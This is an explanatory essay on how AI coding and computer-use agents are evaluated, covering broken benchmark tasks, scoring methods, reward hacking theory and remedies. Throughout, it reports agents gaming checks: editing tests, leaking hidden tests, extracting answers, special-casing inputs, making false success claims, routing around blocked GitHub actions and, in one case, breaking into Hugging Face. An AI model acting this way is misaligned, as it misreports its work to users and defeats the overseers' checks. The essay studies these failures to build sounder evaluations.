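OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly flawed. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements, and tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose weak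 tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

The best models' score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score means 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. So at least 56 passes by the first count, or 105 by the second, came from broken tasks. Weak tests could account for some of these passes, and copying for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

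OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so it helps that an outsider reached a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's higher figure also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. Neither of OpenAI's reviews looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share of flawed tasks could be higher.

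### One model, three time horizons

Benchmark makers can fix a test that requires a particular function name. It is harder to decide how to treat an attempt that passes the check by breaking the rules, and for one model that decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

The research organization METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need.

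METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%. Such a curve can take the form

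p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The measure also depends on what counts as one task. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that can't easily be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a thousand one-hour tasks. Without this rule, anyone could lengthen an agent's horizon by combining problems it can already solve.

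METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

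METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times, and cheats and passes the check four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the long tasks in a test give similar results, the agent's horizon (the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%) is shorter than those tasks when cheating counts as failure and longer when it counts as success. When an agent passes most of even the longest tasks, the fitted curve doesn't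 fall to 50% until far beyond the length of any task in the test.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent completes the task within the rules. This may understate the agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without it. Discarding the attempts in which the agent cheated would be fair if it cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding removes attempts that would probably have failed, which makes the success rate too high. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent passes the check by any means.

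METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. All of them depend on how well its reviewers detect cheating, because an attempt in which they miss it counts as a success under every method. Discarding the known cases left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Both larger figures are far above that limit, and so is the upper end of the interval for the smallest. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have produced different figures.

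The method changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

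The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three for someone who wants to delegate work, because a user can't accept an attempt that breaks their rules. These data don't firmly establish the most the model could do if it followed the rules. All three figures are hard to interpret without the rule for counting success.

### Full marks, partial credit and subgoals

Scoring an attempt as a pass or a fail also discards information about how far the agent got, which matters more as tasks get longer. The benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 desktop software tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). A pass-or-fail score would give zero both to an agent that achieved nothing and to one that missed only a final step. OSWorld 2.0 therefore gives partial credit by comparing the final state with a list of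 checkpoints, 27.25 per task on average. The agent may meet them in any order. Code handles most of the checks. Language models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits its context, and these account for 11.53% of the total score.

*RSIAgent* (2026) tests agents on this benchmark and reports a partial and a binary score. If sᵢ is the credit for task i, between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

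Partial = 100 · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 · (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Suppose agent A earns 0.9 on each of ten tasks, while agent B completes five and earns nothing on the other five. With partial credit, A scores 90% and B scores 50%. If only completed tasks count, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%. A user who needs finished work should choose B, but a developer might prefer to work on A, since a single recurring fault may be all that keeps it from finishing.

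*RSIAgent* counted one of its 82 tasks as zero because the task's setup failed, leaving it without a valid score. This can lower either score by at most 1.2 points.

An evaluation can also score the intermediate steps an agent completes. To compare the methods, suppose the customer who placed order 1182 has chosen a refund. The shop checks four facts about the final state: her choice is on record, the refund is on record, she has received a message about the result, and the kettle order is unchanged. It also lists four subgoals: check the policy, record her choice, pay the refund, and tell her the result.

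| What the agent does | Yes or no | Credit for the final state | Subgoals completed at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Everything except pay, and tells her that the payment failed | No | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Everything, but then takes the refund back | No | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Everything except check the policy | Yes | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Everything | Yes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

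The yes-or-no score doesn't show how close the agent came when the payment failed. Partial credit gives an idle agent 25%, because the kettle order was already in the right state before the agent started. It also gives 75% to an agent that leaves the customer without her money, which is the part she cares about. The shop could give the payment more weight, but someone would have to choose the weights. Subgoal scoring shows whether the agent checked the policy, which the final state doesn't show, but it gives full credit to the agent that issued the refund and then reversed it.

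*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 305 computer tasks, divides each task into subgoals that depend on one another, with an average of 9.2 per task. A language model examines the record of each attempt, including screenshots, and decides which steps completed a subgoal. A subgoal counts as complete if any step completed it. This is an "eventually" condition, so an agent that later undoes its work may keep the credit.

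The ranking of the models depends on whether we count whole tasks or subgoals:

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |

Opus 4.8 comes first on whole tasks, and Luna, the smallest and cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models, comes first on subgoals. If all tasks had the same number of subgoals, Opus 4.8 would have missed about 60% of the subgoals in the tasks it didn't complete, and Luna about 27%. Luna seems to fail slightly more often but get much further before it does. The gap in whole tasks is only about ten out of 305, which could easily be chance.

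The judge's decision on whether a subgoal was complete matched the human label for 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% that human reviewers reached. But the judge was much worse than people at recognizing subgoals that couldn't be done. The step-by-step record also showed that Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but spent more than 50 steps on irrelevant actions, which a check of the final state could not detect.

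A list of subgoals can also penalize a good agent. The shop's agent may find her choice already on record and have no reason to record it again. If the judge requires every listed step, it will mark down the more efficient attempt. Subgoal scores are most useful for finding where agents fail, while whole-task scores better show whether they finish the work.

### Success at least once and success every time

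An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next. Anthropic describes two ways to summarize several attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and

pass^k = p^k

is the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, three attempts give

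pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

With ten attempts, the figures are more than 99.99% and about 6%. Both describe the same agent, so anyone who quotes one should state which measure it is and how many attempts it covers.

The pass@k metric is reasonable for a programmer who can run ten attempts in separate copies of a project and keep the one that works. The shop can't do this with refunds, because every attempt may send money to a real customer. It needs the agent to be right each time, so pass^k suits it better.

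False passes also inflate pass@k. If the verifier has an independent 10% chance of accepting each failed attempt, an agent that never succeeds has a measured pass@10 of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The formulas apply to one task at a time, and applying them to an average over many tasks can give badly wrong results. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume a 50% success rate for the mixed third, the average is 50%. Applying the formulas to that average gives a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. Applying them to each group and then averaging gives 62.5% and 37.5%. Using the overall average therefore overestimates how much retrying helps, because the agent always fails at a third of the tasks, and it also underestimates the agent's consistency.

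### Writing a sound evaluation task

Anthropic's guide gives several rules for writing evaluation tasks, and the audits show why each is needed. One rule is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict, and the disputed airline task broke it. If one clerk would accept a refund on order 1182 and another would insist on asking the customer first, an agent's score depends on which clerk wrote the check. Agreement doesn't guarantee a sound task, though. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and later reviewers still found flaws in dozens.

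A task should also have a reference solution, an example of correct work that passes every check. It proves that the task can be solved and that the checks accept at least one correct answer. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to research tasks in which agents try to improve a published scientific model. They admit a task only if they can first reproduce the published result and two reviewers agree that the reproduction matches the paper. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether an agent had improved the model or had just run it under different conditions. In a pilot study on 12 unprepared tasks, agents manipulated the evaluation in 5, for instance by reporting results only for a favourable part of the data. So Zhong and colleagues also keep the final test data away from the agent and have a separate agent compute the score.

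One reference solution isn't enough to detect a check that is too strict. The original repairs in SWE-bench passed because they used the function names that the tests expected. Task designers should also try a correct solution that takes a different route, and a few plausible wrong ones that the check ought to reject. An agent that does nothing is the easiest of these to try. Designers also need to rerun the reference solution periodically, because tasks can break when their environment changes, as 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld did when websites changed. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its own set, updated 53 and added 73.

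The task should state everything that the check requires. Otherwise, an agent can follow the instructions and still fail. In one benchmark that Anthropic examined, an agent had to write a script and was not told where to save it, but the tests could pass only if the script was in a particular place.

A task can follow this rule and still be challenging, because a requirement can be clear without being spelled out as a step. If the task tells the agent to ask the customer which remedy she wants, it no longer tests whether the agent would have thought of asking. The shop can instead give the agent the policy, which lets customers choose, and expect it to work out that it needs her choice. OpenAI's reviewers applied a similar standard when they excused descriptions whose gaps an engineer could fill by reading the nearby code. The tests can also stay secret, so the task might state that refunds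 must take discounts into account without revealing which discounted order the script will use.

If no agent passes a task, evaluators should check the task before drawing conclusions about the agents. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. An agent with a 5% chance of success would fail 100 independent attempts only 0.6% of the time, so such a result makes even modest ability unlikely. But an agent with a 1% chance would do so 37% of the time, so a very hard task can look the same as an impossible one. Reviewers found no serious flaw in about 40% of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited because o3 kept failing them. Since the score alone can't distinguish a hard task from a broken one, evaluators have to read the attempts and run the reference solution.

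A task that every agent passes may also be flawed. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web software, they found that agents repeatedly passed one kind of attack by reaching the target server through a shortcut inside the test's own network. Closing the shortcut lowered the agents' success rate by 10 percentage points.

A set of sound tasks can still reward the wrong habit. Anthropic recommends including both cases where the agent should do something and cases where it shouldn't. Besides customers who want refunds, the shop's set should include customers who want a new lamp, customers who write after the 30 days, and customers who haven't decided.

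## Why verifiable success conditions matter, and how they can mislead

The flaws in published benchmarks might suggest that success conditions cause more trouble than they are worth. The shop could give its agent a general instruction, read the agent's reports, and save the cost of scripts and phone calls. The argument against doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some criterion directs an unsupervised agent's work and ends it.
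2. If nobody else can verify whether the criterion holds, the agent's own report decides whether the work is done.
3. Agents' reports on their own work are unreliable.
4. Therefore, anyone who trains agents, delegates work to them or has to answer for that work needs a criterion that others can check.

### Whether the premises hold

An agent without a stated success condition still stops when the model makes no further tool request, so its criterion is whatever leads the model to stop. Even a request like "Look through the order records and tell me if anything seems odd" requires the agent to decide which records to open and when it has seen enough. The first premise therefore seems safe, but it means only that a criterion exists, and that criterion may be a bad one.

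The second premise is too strong as worded, because somebody has to be able to verify the criterion but doesn't have to do so every time. The shop could wait for customers to complain or rely on the agent's track record, and both involve checking. A complaint is a late check, made only by customers who bother to write, and a track record depends on earlier checks. Suppose the shop checks 300 randomly chosen reports and finds no false ones. It can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such reports are false, because if 1% were false, a sample of 300 would contain no false reports only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). After that, it can accept reports on similar work without checking each one.

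False completion claims in customer-service tests show that the third premise is true of many agents, though the rate of such claims varies widely between models. A future model might report its failures faithfully, but the shop still couldn't learn this from the reports themselves. Better reporting would therefore let the shop check less often, but not stop checking.

Delegation and accountability both depend on verifiable success conditions. Suppose the customer who placed order 1182 says she asked for a new lamp, and the only evidence against her is a field the agent filled in. The shop can't tell whether she, the agent or the manager's instruction is at fault, so it doesn't know what to correct. Training needs a separate explanation, because checks used in training change the agent as well as measure its work.

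### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times and a program checks each attempt. The program might compare the final answer with the known one or run tests on code. It scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

One common method compares the attempts at the same task with each other. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, its score is

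Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes the model's choices in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

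The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach widely known in January 2025 with its model R1. The company trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and similar problems, rewarding it for correct results and for putting the answer in the required format. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge, partly because the model might learn to exploit it. No person had to grade the attempts, so training could use a very large number of them. R1-Zero is the best evidence that training benefits from a criterion others can check.

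If one of the two passing attempts is a false pass, the same formula also gives it +1.73, and training reinforces whatever trick produced it. The tasks that teach a model most may also be the ones where false passes occur. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) began as a search for useful training tasks, identified as those that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. It then examined leading coding models' attempts at these tasks and found that the models tended to get the answer from somewhere instead of working it out.

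### What carries over to unchecked work

Training on automatically checked problems is much more valuable if the gains extend to work that no program can check. DeepSeek's experience suggests that they don't extend to all such work. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, because its rewards penalized neither fault. For the released R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and a later training stage that used models of human preferences for general requests.

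METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* gives further evidence from a small experiment with an agent that worked on real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. The experiment shows that work can pass a program's checks without meeting other requirements, though it doesn't show how the agent's training produced this pattern.

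Cheating learned in training can also carry over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) examined models that had learned to cheat while training with verifiable rewards, and found that they also cheated on other programming problems, including harder ones. The lower cheating rate on the harder problems is weak evidence that the models had become more honest, because shortcuts may be more difficult to find in those problems.

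The effects may extend beyond programming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an Anthropic experiment in which learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, perhaps because the model was then following instructions when it did so, but researchers later found gaps in this method too.

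Improved reasoning may still help with unchecked work, but to find out how much, somebody has to judge samples of that work, which is itself a kind of check.

### The objection from optimization

The main objection to verifiable success conditions is that a condition that predicts success among ordinary attempts may stop predicting it when a training process, or an agent with many tries, searches for whatever satisfies the condition. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to appear more selective and raise their ratings.

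Suppose the shop's agent uses one of two methods in each training attempt. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and the check accepts it only when it succeeds. A trick never helps the customer, but the check accepts it 90% of the time. At first the agent uses the trick in 1% of its attempts. After each round, the developer trains a new version to imitate the attempts that passed.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass the check | Attempts that really succeed |
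|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 45% | 36% |
| 6 | 57% | 68% | 17% |
| 9 | 94% | 87% | 3% |

Each round multiplies the odds of the trick by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. At the start, about 98% of the attempts the check accepts are real successes. By the ninth round only about 3% are, even though the check hasn't changed. A developer who validated the check on the original agent would have no reason to suspect this.

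The example assumes that the honest method never improves. In practice, training can improve both the score and the real result for a while before the real result collapses. Training on an imperfect score also doesn't always end badly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with deliberately imperfect rewards in which hacking appeared in five of nine settings.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

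Skalse and colleagues asked when this separation is impossible. They call the reward that represents what we really want the true reward, and the one used in its place the proxy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. The true reward and the proxy are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

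In other words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom leaves out the kitchen but is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms together.

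Ignoring differences in value is also safe in some cases and unsafe in others. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5. In this environment, leaving out details is safe as long as they don't outweigh the details the proxy keeps.

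If the robot can choose at random, the proxy that omits only the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true measure. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, has an expected proxy score of 0.9 and an expected true score of 1.9. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the second has the higher true score.

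Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If neither of two such sums is constant and they rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The same problem arises when only policies that score close to the best possible are considered. But for a finite set of policies, there is always some useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable.

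The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A rule such as "No refund above $50 before approval" fits only if the state records whether a human has approved the refund. The theorem also doesn't predict which policies training will find. A proxy counts as hackable even if no agent would ever discover any of the policies it misranks, or if it merely undervalues the better policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing reward that gives no credit for solving climate change, which an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do anyway.

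*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a developer would worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the agent before training, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this standard, the shop's agent was reward hacking after three rounds, because its real success rate had fallen below the original 40%. An agent whose real success rate rose to 50% while its score rose to 90% would not be reward hacking overall, though it would still have taken shortcuts in many attempts.

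A manager should therefore not expect to write a simplified check that is safe against every possible behaviour. The theorem does not determine how large the damage will be, but it suggests limiting it by restricting what the agent can do or by optimizing less.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists found a related problem in how firms pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs that combine work that is easy to measure with work that isn't. They discuss the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests didn't cover.

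In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each activity, and the employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort. In the main version, the burden on the worker depends on total effort, regardless of how it is divided. A bonus for one activity then encourages more work overall but also draws effort away from the other activities.

Suppose a clerk at the shop willingly works eight hours for a fixed wage and divides her time as the manager asks. She closes tickets for m hours and spends u hours finding out what customers want. Her work is worth 40√m + 40√u dollars to the shop, so the first hours of each activity are the most valuable. If she spends four hours on each, her work is worth $160.

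The manager can count closed tickets but can't measure how well she listens, so he offers a bonus of $2 for each hour's worth of tickets. She now works nine hours, all on tickets, because an hour of listening is just as tiring and earns nothing extra. Her work is worth only $120, and the bonus costs $18. The shop gets an extra hour of work but ends up $58 worse off. A smaller bonus wouldn't help, since in this simple case even ten cents would lead her to spend all her time on tickets.

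Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when part of the job is easy to measure. The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the case for rewarding another that competes with it. Employers can also split the job so that one person does the measurable work for a bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage.

An agent doesn't tire or want money, so training one is only loosely comparable to paying a worker. But each attempt has limited time and room for text, and if the reward counts only closed tickets, training gives the agent no reason to use either to ask what the customer wants. Using a check only to monitor the agent, and not to train it, is like paying a worker a fixed wage. The shop can still learn from the number of closed tickets without training the agent to raise it.

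### Experiments with contradictory tests

It is often hard to tell whether an agent solved a problem or found a way around it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this difficulty by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, one specification implied that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test required 3. Other tasks included two tests that required different results for the same input. The agents were supposed to follow the specification, so any attempt that passed must have violated it.

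A language model wrote the altered tests. For the larger SWE-bench tasks, the researchers removed any altered test that passed with either the original fix or no code change. Agents could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. By default, they could edit the test files, although they were instructed not to.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result had changed, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input, gave different answers on repeated calls, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

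These rates describe what agents do when no honest route exists, so they can't tell us how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. They are useful for comparing remedies, because the tasks stay the same:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short | o3 | More than 85% | 33% |
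| Stricter instructions | Large | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Large | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a human | Large | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a human | Large | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The tasks in the table all had contradictory tests. The strictest instructions told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test and explain what was wrong. The loosest told it both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some agents may have guessed that the tests mattered more. Ambiguous instructions can't explain all the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the short tasks when the instructions didn't mention passing the tests. Clearer instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short tasks but reduced it much less on large ones.

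### Whether agents know they are cheating

In its 2025 work, METR read the models' written reasoning and found that they knew they were going against what the user wanted when they cheated. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) suggests this is less clear. According to Rogero, 72% of the hacking episodes in that study included an explicit rationale, and the models often described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

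Both can be true. Models differ, and even a person can know that a shortcut is unwelcome and still find a justification for it. The remedy depends on which one applies. If an agent misunderstands what the shop permits, a clearer rule should help. If it knows the rule and breaks it, the shop needs a check that detects the violation or a limit that prevents it.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer measurements of reward hacking vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited none of the tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. DeepSeek had chosen simple checks for training R1-Zero partly to avoid reward hacking. This suggests that checking results with a program doesn't prevent a model from learning to look for shortcuts, though one model's score can't establish that its training caused the behaviour.

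Rogero collects several higher figures. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding test. The software company Cursor had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. The research organization Transluce found severe cases of false success claims or weakened oversight in nearly 2% of conversations between coding agents and real users.

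These percentages measure different things. The first counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded; the second counts only passes; and the third covers ordinary use and includes other kinds of misconduct. None of them gives a general rate of cheating, but they show that a model with no recorded cheating on one test may still cheat on another. Rogero notes that in Thaman's study, models that didn't hack standard tasks could start to do so on harder versions.

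It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern, except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* (2026) found less reward hacking from more capable models. More capable agents seem to find more elaborate shortcuts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked.

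Training may directly increase an agent's attention to the grader. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gave the model o3 different beliefs about what the user and the grading program preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 tended to favour the grader's, increasingly so as its training progressed.

### A database that stored nothing

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its values in a predictable way, so the program kept only the starting number and recalculated each value when the test requested it.

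Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two faults behind this false pass. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they write down. Nobody had written that a database must keep the values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use ("model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model). The test used predictable values, but real users store names, photographs and passwords that no program can recalculate.

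If P is the program, R the written requirements, M the assumed conditions and E the evaluator, the test establishes only that

E(P, R, M) = pass

Users need a program that does what they want in the real world. A third fault, the evaluation gap, occurs when the evaluation (E) accepts a program that breaks the written requirements (R) under the assumed conditions (M), for instance because the tests cover too few cases. A formal proof can close that gap, but it can't show that R and M are right.

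The requirement gap and the model gap need different repairs. Unpredictable test values would have exposed the fault in this database, but the requirement to store values would still have been missing. Adding that requirement wouldn't have made the test values more realistic. In another case, an optimizer had to balance the load among an AI system's parts, known as experts, and improved its score by sending some of them no work. Realistic traffic wouldn't have fixed this, because the objective didn't require every expert to receive work.

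Both kinds of gap can affect order 1182. The manager created a requirement gap by writing "refund" when the policy let the customer choose. The shop would create a model gap if it tested its agent with a payment service that always responds immediately, because the real service sometimes takes the money and loses the confirmation.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that these gaps are closed in an open, changing world. People often recognize what they want only when they see something else, and nobody can prove from a description of the world that it includes everything important. Some narrow problems are exceptions. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a test can cover them all. But passing that test shows only that the sums are right, not that the circuit works when it gets hot.

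The requirement gap also occurs in mathematics. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports that researchers compared a written OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid motion with the version that a proof-checking program had accepted. In one place, the checked version used a stronger assumption and so proved a weaker result. The researchers concluded that the program hadn't verified the written proof as presented, not that the proof was wrong.

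### Hidden and varied checks

An agent can't easily tailor its work to a test it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell to nearly zero. But performance on the original, solvable tasks also fell, because honest agents use tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, though agents could still write code that recognized particular inputs.

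A developer can give the agent some tests to work with and keep others hidden for the final verdict. The hidden tests gradually become less useful if the agent can keep submitting, because each verdict can reveal something about them. Ten yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities, and messages that name the failed test reveal more. When Zhong and colleagues allowed repeated submissions, the average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

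Varying the inputs would have caught the database that stored nothing, but not the manager's mistake on order 1182, because every variant would still have required a refund.

### Constraints on means

The shop can also limit how the agent works. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as a substitute for incentives and find that employers should restrict outside activities most when the main work is hard to measure. Similarly, an agent whose results are hard to check should have fewer tools. Lorica recommends enforcing important limits through permissions and isolated environments, because a written warning doesn't prevent the agent from breaking them. A payment tool that rejects unapproved refunds above $50 is safer than an instruction to ask first.

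But each limit covers only the methods somebody thought of. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. A whitelist that permits only named actions is stronger, but it can't stop an agent from misusing an action it needs. The shop's agent must be able to write to customers, so permission settings can't prevent it from leaving out the delivery time.

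### Rewarding an honest report of failure

If every failure earns zero, an agent that can't succeed honestly has little to lose by cheating. In ImpossibleBench, letting models flag a task for a human sharply reduced cheating by OpenAI's models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This option only gave the models a way to stop, and a developer could go further by rewarding honest reports of failure in training.

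The size of the reward matters. Suppose a pass earns 1 and an unreported failure earns 0. Let p be the chance of honest success, q the chance that a trick passes the check, and h the reward for reporting failure. The agent does best to report failure instead of cheating if h is greater than q, and to try honestly instead of giving up if p is greater than h. The reward therefore has to satisfy

q < h < p

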